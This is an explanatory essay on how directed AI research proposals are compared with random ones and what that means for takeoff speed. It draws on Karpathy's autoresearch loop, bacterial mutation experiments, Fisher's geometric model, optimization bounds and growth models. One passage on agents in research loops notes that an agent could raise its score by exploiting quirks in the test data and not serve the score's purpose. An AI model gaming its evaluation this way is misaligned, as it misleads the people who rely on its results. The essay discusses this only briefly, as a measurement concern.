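# Directed and Random Improvement in AI-Automated Research, and the Effect on Takeoff Speed

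## The question, and what "random" and "directed" mean

AI research proceeds largely by experiment. A researcher changes a model's design or the way it trains, measures whether the result is better, and keeps the change if it is. AI systems now do a growing share of proposing changes, writing the code, running the experiments and judging the outcomes. Their proposals might be aimed at improvements, as a good researcher's are, or they might be closer to random changes filtered by a test. How fast AI capability could grow depends partly on how closely each description fits.

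In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Such a process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, which means that AI improves AI in a way that makes the improved system better at making the next improvement. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

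Experts disagree widely about this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards highly automated AI research or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will be enough to reconcile their views.

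Any such forecast has to assume something about how good AI systems are at choosing what to try. Suppose that blind guessing finds one improvement in every 300 tries and an AI system finds one in every 30. Research then goes ten times as fast as it would by guessing, but that factor stays at ten year after year. Now suppose that each improvement also makes the system better at choosing what to try, so that one in 30 becomes one in 20 and then one in 10. The gaps between improvements then shrink and progress can accelerate, unless the remaining improvements become harder to find just as quickly.

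### One loop, step by step

A research loop is a repeated cycle in which a system proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or discards it. The best-known small example is *autoresearch*, a program that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). Only three of its files matter. The first prepares the data and contains the test, and the AI must not change it. The second, the training script, defines a small language model and the procedure that trains it. The third is a page of instructions that a person writes in plain language.

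The proposer, the part of the loop that produces candidate changes, is a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands. It reads the training script and picks an idea to try, such as a different learning rate (how far the small model adjusts itself after each error) or a new arrangement of layers. It edits the script, and training runs for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor. The evaluator, the test that decides whether a candidate stays, then computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of text it did not train on. A lower score means better prediction. If the score has fallen, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous version. It records the outcome in either case, as described in the design summary in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance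 Engineers* (2026), and starts again without human supervision.

Because each experiment runs for a fixed five minutes, the loop can complete about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night. The fixed time also makes experiments comparable whatever the agent has changed, but results from different hardware are not comparable. A change that slows learning at first and helps only after an hour of training would fail this test.

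According to Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. The hit rate, the share of proposals that are real improvements, was just under 3 percent. Kahn points out that this was not recursive self-improvement, because the agent was adjusting a different and much smaller model than itself. The agent was no more capable at the 700th experiment than at the first, apart from having a longer record to consult.

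Some critics told Karpathy that this was part of AutoML, a family of methods for automating the design of machine-learning systems that large companies had used for years. Kahn writes that AutoML tends to rely on random variations or evolutionary algorithms, whereas an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that the older methods were useless by comparison: "This is an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". Settling this argument requires a definition of "random" that a proposer can be tested against, and biologists have spent a century working on one.

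### What biologists mean by random mutation

In everyday speech, a random event is one with no cause, or one whose possible outcomes are all equally likely. Mutations are random in neither sense. *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* (Merlin, 2010) shows from the founding texts of modern evolutionary theory that the biologists who wrote them knew this. Radiation, heat and mustard gas all cause mutations. After the discovery of DNA's structure, biologists found "hot spots" that mutate at least ten times as readily as other sites, and learned that ultraviolet light tends to alter stretches where thymine, one of the four DNA bases, repeats. *What is mutation?* (Fitzgerald and Rosenberg, 2019) quotes an earlier passage in which Darwin called "chance" a "wholly incorrect expression" for variation, though useful for admitting ignorance of its causes.

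Biologists make a narrower claim when they call mutation random. Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the theory's founders, called it "a random process with respect to the adaptive needs of the species". Merlin makes this more precise with the causal claim that no physical or chemical process responds to an organism's circumstances by producing specifically the mutations that would benefit it. Requiring statistical independence would be too strong, because a badly adapted organism has more room to improve, so a given mutation is more likely to help it. The biologists Merlin discusses accepted this and still called mutation "random".

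Mutation can also be biased in ways that affect the course of evolution. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes an experiment in which Couce and colleagues exposed 192 lines of *Escherichia coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines came from ordinary bacteria and others from strains prone to particular kinds of DNA error, regardless of what the bacteria needed. The review counts this among the experiments that establish, by direct manipulation, that mutation bias can alter the course of adaptation.

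Variation in a research loop can be called blind if the chance of producing a candidate change does not depend on whether the change would help. Blind variation can still be biased. For example, a program might alter the learning rate far more often than anything else, regardless of whether doing so would help.

### The fluctuation test, and the dispute over directed mutation

Biologists in the 1940s could not watch a mutation happen, but Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found an indirect way to check what had prompted it. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, it kills nearly all of them, but a few resistant cells survive and pass their resistance on. Contact with the virus may cause the resistance, or those cells may have mutated earlier, during ordinary growth, in which case the virus only killed the others.

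The two explanations predict different amounts of scatter in the number of surviving colonies. Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures in parallel, each started from 50 to 500 cells, then spread them on plates with an excess of virus and counted the colonies that survived. If the virus induces resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant at the same moment, so the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If mutations arise during growth, the counts should vary more, because earlier mutations leave more resistant descendants. In a culture that doubles ten times, a mutation in the first doubling can leave up to 1,024 resistant cells at the end, while one that comes after eight doublings leaves four (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024, *Historical Highlight*).

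We can derive the size of the effect in a few lines. Let *a* be the mutation rate, *N* the final number of cells, and *t* the growing time, in units where the population grows as e^t.

- Mutations that happened a time τ before the count arose at an average rate of *a*N·e^(−τ), because the culture was smaller then. Each has since grown into a clone of e^τ cells.
- Multiplying the two gives their contribution to the mean, which is *a*N whatever the value of τ. Over the whole period the mean is therefore *a*N·t.
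- Their contribution to the variance involves the square of the clone size, which makes it *a*N·e^τ. Over the whole period this adds up to *a*N·(e^t − 1).

The ratio of variance to mean is (e^t − 1)/t, which is about 148 after ten doublings, compared with 1 under the rival hypothesis. In a small set of cultures, the rarest early mutations usually don't occur, so the measured ratio is lower but still far above 1. Luria and Delbrück compared the situation to a slot machine, which returns less than most players put in and occasionally pays a jackpot.

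Luria and Delbrück found the jackpots. As a check on the method, they took ten samples from a single culture, which had a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15. In another experiment, ten separate cultures had a mean of 62 and a variance of 3,498. In a series of 87 cultures, 29 contained no resistant bacteria and four contained more than 200. Luria and Delbrück concluded that the mutations had occurred independently of the virus, but said it remained to be seen whether this was a general rule. They were right to be cautious, because about half of all bacteria have CRISPR-Cas systems, which store fragments of viral DNA and use them to recognise the virus later. Greenspan and Kukan observe that the result would have been less clear if the chosen strain had had a working CRISPR-Cas system.

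In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reopened the question with an experiment on starving bacteria, which Frenoy and Bonhoeffer (2018) describe in *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress*. The cells carried a broken copy of a gene for digesting lactose, and lactose was their only food, so they could not grow. Yet cells with a repaired gene kept appearing after plating, at a rate and with a timing that seemed incompatible with mutants present at the start. Some biologists wondered whether the cells could sense which mutation would help and produce it more often, much as Lamarck had supposed that organisms adapt to their needs and pass on the changes.

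Two less startling explanations replaced that one. In the first, starvation triggers a stress response that raises the mutation rate across the whole genome. In the second, the broken gene still works very slightly, so cells that happen to carry extra copies of it can grow a little, and the extra copies provide more places where a repairing mutation could occur. Neither requires mutations to favour what is useful. *Evidence for Retromutagenesis as a Mechanism for Adaptive Mutation in Escherichia coli* also attributes the Lamarckian appearance to hidden mechanisms in which mutation still comes before selection, while noting continued controversy about how much each mechanism contributes.

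This episode is useful for thinking about research loops because it distinguishes more tries from better tries. A starving cell that mutates faster increases its throughput, but each mutation is only as likely to help as before. Directed mutation would raise the odds that each mutation helps.

The dispute is not fully settled, because mutation could fall somewhere between random and directed. Fitzgerald and Rosenberg review evidence that stress-induced mutations cluster near DNA breaks, especially within a thousand base pairs on either side. Breaks may be more common in active genes, which under stress could be the ones where a change is most likely to matter. Mutations would then occur more often where they could help, without the helpful changes themselves being favoured, though Fitzgerald and Rosenberg say more work is needed to show this. *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement*,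 which dissents from the standard view, goes further. It argues that the mutations behind adaptation are neither accidents nor responses to immediate need, because their probability depends on information already in the genome. Whether or not this is right, such a position is hard to classify as simply random or directed, so a comparative definition works better.

### Directed compared with what

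Variation is directed if its candidate changes are more likely to help than those from a stated blind baseline that uses the same resources. Variation can be more or less directed, and the term has no clear meaning unless the baseline is specified.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. If the blind proposer swaps random characters in the training script, almost every candidate will fail to run, and any competent programmer will do far better. If it draws random values for settings already known to matter, within ranges already known to be sensible, it will do much better, and a clever proposer will have less of an advantage. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, built a baseline of this second kind from Karpathy's own script. A program extracted 14 adjustable settings, the researchers set a range for each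 by hand, and random search drew values uniformly from those ranges. They acknowledge that choosing the ranges took some knowledge of the field, so the "blind" baseline already included a little human direction.

Both proposers must also start from the same script, because a badly tuned one offers easy gains to anybody, just as a mutation is more likely to help a badly adapted organism. A 3 percent hit rate is much harder to achieve on a script that experts have polished for years than on a neglected one.

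Comparing search methods on equal terms is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues gave every method 24 hours of training time. About 56 percent of the random configurations ran out of memory, but those runs crashed in under 30 seconds, while a full run took five minutes. Random search therefore ran about 568 trials, compared with about 320 for a method that seldom crashed. Comparing the methods per trial would have hidden how little time the failures took. Counting only training time still favours language models in one respect, because it leaves out the time they take to generate proposals, and random search needs almost none.

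Bacteriologists have made the same mistake, taking uncounted tries, in this case cell divisions, for a higher chance of success per try. The standard way of estimating a mutation rate infers the number of divisions from the final population size, so it misses divisions offset by deaths. When Frenoy and Bonhoeffer corrected for deaths, the apparent effect of one antibiotic on the mutation rate fell from 14-fold to sixfold, and the effect of another disappeared.

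### Four places where direction can enter

So far the definition covers only the proposals. Direction can also enter a loop through the selection of proposals, the information kept between rounds, and the choice of goal.

Directed proposals succeed more often than random ones. An agent that has read which kinds of layer tend to train quickly should waste fewer experiments than one that picks layers at random. Some of that knowledge may come from the surrounding program instead of the model. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* observes that purpose-built research systems come with fixed experiment cycles, specialised roles for different agents and rules about when to verify a result. These features make the agents more reliable, but they also make it hard to tell how much the agent itself contributes.

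Selection gives even natural evolution a direction, and its effects are easy to mistake for those of directed proposals because most people see only what survived. The biologist Jon Seger explained in Scientific American that mutations that arose at random can look as if they had been attracted to certain parts of the genome, since most of the others vanished, often within a generation. Similarly, the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent kept would look purposeful however they had been generated. Judging whether the proposals were directed requires looking at all 700, especially the 680 that failed.

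Memory lets the outcome of one round influence the next. The improved script is a kind of memory, as a genome is, but a research loop can also record its failures. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent designs interpretable statistical models over a typical run of 50 to 200 rounds. After each round, it writes the model's name, basic idea and scores to a file for later use. The researchers enter the scores of existing models before the run begins, so even the first proposal can build on them. Having a record doesn't guarantee using it well. Ferreira and colleagues showed two language-model methods the full history of earlier trials, including every out-of-memory crash, yet the methods crashed in 48 and 61 percent of their trials, compared with 56 percent for random search, which uses no history.

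Before any of this, someone has to choose the goal. In autoresearch a person chose validation bits per byte, and the agent cannot alter the test. An agent that chose which problem to spend the next hundred experiments on would have a kind of influence that Karpathy's agent lacks. Even when the goal is fixed, a better score may not serve the purpose behind it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents in such loops pursue the intended objective or the literal one, using a task of aligning text with Quran recitations. The best resulting program did about ten times better than the existing hand-built system on data held back from the agents, so that improvement was real. But an agent could also raise a score by exploiting quirks in the test data. Its proposals would then be highly directed towards raising the score and perhaps blind to the score's purpose, so any claim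 that a proposal is "more likely to help" has to specify what it would help achieve.

### Some hard cases

Random search with a good filter is the simplest test of these distinctions. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the random arm started at a score of about 0.991 and reached 0.9873 on average over three runs (lower is better). Each draw was limited only by the search ranges and did not depend on earlier draws. The model still improved because the evaluator picked out the best draw. Improvement alone is therefore no evidence that the proposals were directed. To show direction, a proposer has to beat random draws that use the same filter for the same amount of time.

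Animal breeding combines directed selection with blind mutation. The breeder wants a particular trait, remembers pedigrees and chooses which animals to mate, but has no say over which mutations occur. After twenty generations, a random newborn from this stock will be much closer to what the breeder wants than a random newborn from the wild population, because of selection rather than any direction in the mutations. The fair baseline for judging whether a generation's variation is directed is therefore blind variation from the same parents. In a research loop, the equivalent is blind edits to the current best script. If the baseline were the original script instead, later proposals in any loop with a working filter would look directed even if every edit were blind.

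Gradient descent, the procedure by which neural networks learn, is by contrast about as directed as a search can be. It calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters, then moves all of them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The plain version has no selection, because it takes each step without testing it first. The hit rate understates gradient descent's advantage over random search. A very small step in a random direction reduces the error about half the time, so gradient descent's hit rate is only twice as high, but its steps reduce the error by much more. In a network with *d* parameters, a random step typically makes only about 1/√d as much progress as a step of the same length along the gradient. For the model in autoresearch, which has around 50 million parameters, that is roughly one part in 7,000. Computing the gradient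 takes only a few times as much compute as measuring the error once, so comparing the two methods at equal compute does little to close the gap.

Each five-minute experiment in autoresearch trains a small model by gradient descent. The model's parameters change in a highly directed way even if a random number generator produces the edits to its training script, so anyone who calls the process directed or random has to specify which level they mean.

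The last case is a lucky accident that an expert notices. Suppose a researcher forgets to stop a training run, comes back after a long weekend, and sees that a model which had seemed stuck has abruptly mastered its task. No one proposed the experiment, so it was as blind as a mutation. The selection was directed, because it took knowledge to recognise that the result mattered. The goal was directed too, because following up the result meant dropping the original question for a new one. An evaluator that computes one number at the five-minute mark would have missed the finding, although an agent that looks through the full training record might not.

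Karpathy's loop is a mixture of directed and random improvement. It selects changes strictly by one score, a person sets its goal, and it keeps a record that the agent may use well or badly. The critics who brought up AutoML were right that automated loops of proposing and testing changes were not new, but Karpathy may still be right that this loop's proposals are far better than the older ones. To judge that from its 20 improvements in 700 experiments, one would also have to know how many of 700 blind changes to the same script would have passed the same test.

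## How much a directed search gains over a random one

A proposer with hit rate *p* needs 1/*p* tries on average to find an improvement, so one with *k* times the hit rate needs 1/*k* as many. The actual number varies widely by chance. At a hit rate of one in 300, there is a 37 percent chance of finding nothing in the first 300 tries and a 5 percent chance of finding nothing in the first 900.

Such advantages are easiest to compare in bits. A *k*-fold advantage is log₂ *k* bits, and each bit halves the number of tries needed. Suppose again that blind guessing finds one improvement in 300 tries and an AI system finds one in 30. Picking out the one blind proposal in 300 that is an improvement takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. The system's tenfold advantage provides 3.3 of those bits, and the tests provide the other 4.9 by rejecting 29 proposals for every one they keep.

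The calculation changes if better proposals take longer to produce. Suppose an agent thinks for a minute before each five-minute experiment, while a random generator needs no time to think. With ten times the hit rate, the agent finds improvements 8.3 times as fast. If each experiment took one second, the same agent would be about six times slower than the random generator. Direction therefore helps most when experiments are slow, and full training runs, the largest experiments in AI research, are very slow.

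### Small targets in a large space

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, used bits to measure optimization in general. His measure is based on the share of possible outcomes that the optimizer prefers at least as much as the one it achieved. Optimization power is the base-two logarithm of one over that share. If only one design in 1,024 is at least as good as the one an engineer produced, the engineer exerted ten bits. The result depends on how the possible outcomes are weighted before anyone optimizes, so this measure also requires choosing a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such measures, makes the baseline explicit as a "default distribution" over outcomes, meaning what to expect if the optimizer does nothing or takes some default action.

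A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Someone who builds and tests all 1,024 designs gets the same ten bits as someone who picks the best one immediately, and exhaustive search always gets the highest possible score. Yudkowsky treated effort separately and defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains. Efficiency is what matters for a research loop, and splitting the bits between proposer and tests answers the objection, because someone who tests every design gets all ten bits from the tests and none from the proposer.

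### Why random steps fail in many dimensions

How often a random change helps depends heavily on how many things it affects at once. The population geneticist Ronald Fisher showed this in 1930 with a geometric model. The model treats an organism with *n* traits as a point in *n*-dimensional space, at distance *z* from the best combination of traits. A mutation moves the point a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the point ends up closer to the optimum.

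- Let θ be the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum. The new squared distance is z² − 2zr·cos θ + r².
- This is less than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z.
- For a random direction in many dimensions, cos θ is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.
- The chance that the step helps is therefore 1 − Φ(r√n/2z), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

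A random step one-tenth as long as the distance to the optimum helps 31 percent of the time with 100 traits, 6 percent of the time with 1,000, and about three times in ten million with 10,000. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) explains that a step has a reasonable chance of helping only if it is no longer than about z/√n, where z is the distance to the optimum and n is the number of traits. Fisher concluded from this that complex adaptations must come from small mutations.

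Shorter steps restore the hit rate but slow the search. Suppose a blind search keeps a step only if it helps, and always uses the step length that gives the fastest average progress. Its hit rate is then about 27 percent for any large number of dimensions n, but each try removes on average only about 0.2/n of the remaining distance. Halving the distance takes about 340 tries in 100 dimensions and 34,000 in 10,000, so two searches with the same hit rate can differ a hundredfold in speed.

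Later biologists qualified Fisher's conclusion. Hwang and colleagues note that populations often lose slightly beneficial mutations by chance, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. Research loops have a similar problem when two runs of the same script give slightly different scores, because the test then cannot reliably detect very small improvements. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that more complex organisms take larger adaptive steps when the optimum moves, the reverse of the result for a fixed optimum. Fisher's formula suggests this is because helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the optimum moves further away before one appears, and a larger *z* makes larger steps useful.

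It is hard to say what *n* would be for AI research, because the model has one peak and treats every direction alike, while a training script has some settings that matter a lot and many that hardly matter. Still, blind proposals should do far better when they vary 14 chosen settings, as in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, than when they vary the 50 million parameters of the model that the script trains.

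### What a gradient is worth

In *n* dimensions, a random step makes only about 1/√n as much progress as a gradient step of the same length. Random steps must also be about √n times shorter, because in Fisher's model most of a random step goes sideways, and a longer step would do harm. Together, these two factors make random search about *n* times slower than following the gradient.

In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) studied a method that picks a random direction, measures the slope along it, and moves in proportion to that slope. He proved that it usually needs at most *n* times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent, where *n* is the number of variables. In experiments reported in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit* (2011), a method that searches along random directions was about *n* times slower than a gradient method on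 some of the test functions.

In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) give a penalty of at most √d in *d* dimensions, which sounds much smaller because it applies to the rate of convergence. In the noisy problems they study, the error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so making up a factor of √d in error takes *d* times as many steps.

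*Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a cleverer method can't avoid the penalty if it sees only scores. The proof covers smooth, bowl-shaped functions and allows a method to choose each test in light of all earlier ones, use randomness, and compute for as long as it likes between tests. Over a wide range of moderate accuracies, such a method still needs about *d* times as many tests on the hardest of these functions as a good gradient method needs steps. Intuitively, this is because a gradient provides *d* numbers and a score only one. At very high accuracy, the penalty stops growing for quadratic functions, because (*d* + 1)(*d* + 2)/2 scores are enough to work out the whole function.

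These theorems cover only well-behaved functions, but they bear on what an AI researcher can achieve by thinking harder. The evaluator in autoresearch returns one number per experiment, and no one can compute the gradient of that number with respect to a decision such as adding a new kind of layer. A proposer that had only the scores would still face the penalty, even with unlimited thought between experiments. A language model can do better because it has other information, such as why a similar change failed in someone else's network.

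### Where blind changes work anyway

Random changes can work for fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters, although the reasoning above suggests they should be nearly useless. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results in models with several billion parameters using only 30 random variants per round. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, this worked significantly better than reinforcement learning, the usual method of training on rewards.

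The starting point is part of the explanation. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the parameters of models trained on large amounts of text and measured how often the noisy copy did better at a given task. This hit rate of blind variation rose steadily with size in models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They also made thousands of noisy copies, selected the 50 best, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard methods given equal training compute, but it achieved almost nothing when it started from an untrained network of any size.

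Some of the gains were superficial. On a test of school mathematics, where the 50 copies reached 86.7 percent, better-formatted answers contributed 19.0 points of the gain and problems that the original model had got wrong contributed 12.3. Most individual copies also improved at some tasks and got worse at others. The blind hit rate rose as the models became more capable, so a rise in an AI system's hit rate over the years doesn't necessarily mean that its proposals have become more directed. Researchers have to measure the blind baseline again each time they measure the system's hit rate.

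The other part of the explanation is how the search uses its scores. The evolution strategy in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* combines all the random changes it tries instead of keeping only the best one. It weights each change by the number of standard deviations its score is above the group's average, then adds a small multiple of the weighted average to the model. Changes that score below average get negative weights, so the model moves away from them.

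In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 variants per round. Partway through, the hit rate fell to about zero. Nearly every variant was worse than its parent, and often all 30 were, yet the parent kept improving.

This is possible because random steps in so many dimensions all have almost the same length, so overshooting lowers their scores by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score come mostly from some steps pointing slightly uphill. Averaging 30 steps preserves the uphill part, while the sideways parts partly cancel and shrink by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 steps, scaled down to the usual size. This worked, but less well than the average. With smaller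 random steps, more variants beat the parent, but the model trained more slowly because noise hid the differences between variants.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the irrelevant changes from sideways movement accumulate with each round, making direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" in large language models. It therefore restricts the search to a small space built from directions already known to reduce the error. "Ineffective" is too strong for tasks where the direct method has been shown to work, but both papers agree that random steps point almost entirely the wrong way.

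The Sudoku result means that a failed experiment in a research loop can still be informative. Autoresearch restores the old script after every failure, so its filter treats a narrow failure the same as a bad one. An agent that reads the record could use how badly each change failed, even if it had never proposed a successful one.

### More tries or better tries

A laboratory can look for a better design by running more experiments or by improving its proposals. Suppose the payoffs of proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the laboratory keeps the best. The best of 100 averages 2.5 and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. For a laboratory running 100 experiments, raising the mean payoff by about 1.3 standard deviations therefore matches running 100 times as many. Another hundredfold increase, to a million experiments, adds only 1.0.

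A directed search can make better proposals on average than a random one and still find a worse best result, if its proposals vary less. Suppose proposals are normally distributed, and an AI system's are one standard deviation better on average but half as spread out, because it avoids strange ideas. Measured in standard deviations above the random average, the system's best result in ten tries is expected to be 1.8, compared with 1.5 for random search. With 100 tries the system falls behind, 2.3 to 2.5, and with 10,000 the gap grows to 2.9 against 3.9. A cautious system can therefore beat random search in a small trial but do worse when many more experiments are possible.

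How much a directed search gains over a random one depends on how common extreme payoffs are. The exponential distribution has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal, and a Pareto distribution has a much heavier one. If payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, doubling the required payoff cuts the number of proposals that reach it to a quarter, however high the requirement already is.

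| Distribution of payoffs | Average best of 100 | Average best of 10,000 | Effect of 100 times the tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 2.5 | 3.9 | adds 1.3 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 5.2 | 9.8 | adds 4.6 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 (minimum 1) | 18 | 177 | multiplies by 10 |

In the Pareto case, adding 1.3 to every payoff helps only as much as running about 15 more experiments after the first 100. Under a heavy tail, a general rise in quality hardly matters, and a laboratory gains more from running more experiments or from a proposer that finds exceptional ideas more often. Under all three distributions, tripling the chance of a payoff above any high threshold helps as much as running three times as many experiments.

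The tail of the payoff distribution also affects whether a directed proposer's advantage grows. Suppose payoffs are normally distributed, and a proposer that never improves averages one standard deviation more than blind guessing. If an improvement requires a payoff three standard deviations above the blind average, the proposer succeeds 17 times as often as blind guessing. If the requirement rises to four, it succeeds 43 times as often. Its relative advantage has grown, but its own hit rate has fallen from 2.3 percent to 0.13 percent, so the growing advantage would not make progress accelerate.

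### Direction requires knowledge that fits the problem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem counts only tests of new candidates and assumes finitely many candidates and scores.

Suppose there are three possible changes to a training script and each either helps or doesn't, which makes eight possible worlds. Testing the first change leaves four worlds, and the second change helps in two of them whether or not the first one helped. If all eight worlds count equally, a test result gives no information about untested changes, so no strategy can beat testing in random order. The same argument works for any number of changes.

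Almost all of these possible worlds are patternless. In the real world, similar changes tend to have similar effects, and what worked in one network often works in another. Gradient descent relies on the fact that a small step changes the error by a predictable amount. A language model uses other regularities that it learned from papers and code. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how good an AI researcher can become at real problems, but it rules out a search method that is good at everything regardless of the information it has.

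Knowledge cannot help on every problem, because a proposer that does better than random on some problems must do worse on others to leave the average unchanged. Suppose an agent has learned from papers about month-long training runs and keeps proposing changes that help only late in training. In five-minute experiments it could do worse than a random generator, and its fluent explanations would make the error harder to notice. So a proposer's record on familiar problems is weak evidence about its advantage on unfamiliar ones.

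### Random draws in models of economic growth

Economists have long modeled research as a random search. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats each new idea as a random draw that is useful only if it beats the best existing technique. As techniques improve, fewer draws succeed. But if the payoffs have a Pareto tail, productivity can grow at a steady rate for as long as research effort keeps growing. With a Pareto exponent of 2, the best technique improves with the square root of the number of draws, so quadrupling the total research done to date doubles productivity. The model fits a pattern that had puzzled economists, in which the number of researchers rose greatly while patents and productivity growth did not.

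In such a model, suppose the cumulative number of experiments doubles every year, and a new proposer has a fixed directional advantage that makes each experiment as good as ten blind draws. Research then reaches every level of technology log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years earlier than it otherwise would. This lead stays constant, and the long-run growth rate doesn't change. If the number of experiments per year were constant instead, research would reach each level in a tenth of the time.

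Charles Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that blind search can sustain growth even without heavy-tailed payoffs, if new ideas combine old ones. *N* ingredients can make 2^N combinations, because each ingredient is either included or left out. If payoffs follow an exponential distribution, the best payoff grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so the best payoff among 2^N combinations grows in proportion to *N*. Exponential growth in the number of ingredients therefore produces exponential growth in the best recipe's payoff.

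Jones's calculation assumes that someone evaluates all the combinations. Fifty ingredients make about 10^15 combinations. At autoresearch's rate of 12 experiments an hour, a single processor would need about ten billion years to test them all. Without some way to skip most combinations, the search is limited by the number of tests it can run rather than the number of ideas.

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, 2024) models AI as a way to decide which combinations to test. A predictive model ranks the candidates by their chance of success, and the innovator tests them in that order. Each test costs money, so the search may stop before it finds anything. If one of 1,000 candidates works, testing in random order takes about 500 tests on average. A ranking that always puts the one that works somewhere in the top 100 reduces this to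 about 50.

With a good ranking, the hit rate is highest at the start and falls as the search moves down the list. A laboratory that can run only a few tests therefore gets the largest improvement in its hit rate, while one that can test every candidate will find the successful one with or without AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also point out that better predictions may bring little benefit without enough capacity to test them. For example, a laboratory that can test only three hypotheses a day would not speed up if an AI system gave it a thousand excellent ones each day.

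### Learned mutation and recombination

Kortum's draws are independent, but a research loop usually builds on what it has already found. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) provides a theory for systems in which a language model does this. The three operations are generation, which produces a candidate from nothing, mutation, which revises an existing one, and recombination, which merges two or more. Each operation uses part of a fixed budget, and the theory is about how good a solution any strategy can reach, in expectation, within that budget.

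Older genetic algorithms made random changes that took almost no computation, so they could run millions of evaluations. Language-model operations are more likely to help but take much more computation, and recent systems often keep only dozens or a few hundred candidates. Brandenberger and colleagues show that keeping few candidates can greatly slow a search. In their example, the search must find a hidden string of *n* bits. Each generated candidate is a clue that shows whether a random subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and recombination merges two clues into a third. A strategy that can store *w* clues needs a number of steps proportional to w + 2^(n−w). For a 40-bit string, the number of steps is on the order of 40 with 40 stored clues and on the order of a million with 20.

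They built this problem to make diversity essential, so we can't infer from it how much diversity ordinary research needs. Another constructed problem requires generation, mutation and recombination all at once. A loop like autoresearch, which keeps a single current script, would do badly on both kinds of problem, however good its individual edits were, unless its agent could recover discarded ideas from the record.

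Their most relevant result for takeoff uses a very simple model in which each candidate has a value on an unbounded scale. Generation draws the value from a standard normal distribution. Mutation multiplies the parent's value by a number μ and adds random noise, and recombination does much the same with two parents. The best value after *n* operations depends on whether mutation and recombination shrink, preserve or amplify the inherited value.

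- If both shrink it, the best value grows only in proportion to √(2 log n), as it does with independent draws.
- If the better of the two exactly preserves it, the best value grows in proportion to *n*.
- If at least one amplifies it, the best value grows exponentially.

The middle case doesn't require any guidance, although Brandenberger and colleagues present the comparison as one between blind averaging and guided improvement. With μ equal to 1, a random mutation is as likely to hurt as to help, and the search progresses because it keeps an exact copy of its best candidate and discards the failures. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the search reaches a value of about 4,000 after 10,000 successive mutations, while the best of 10,000 independent draws averages 3.9.

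Direction matters in the exponential case, where the average mutation improves its parent by an amount proportional to the parent's value. For AI research, this would mean that better systems make proportionally larger improvements indefinitely, using the same resources per proposal. The theorem assumes this without showing that any language model behaves this way. Fisher's model instead assumes that the search approaches a fixed optimum and that the average gain per try shrinks with the remaining distance. Growth equations for AI progress have to assume something between the two or combine them, because proposers may improve while improvements become harder to find.

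## Where the comparison with mutation and selection fails, and where it holds

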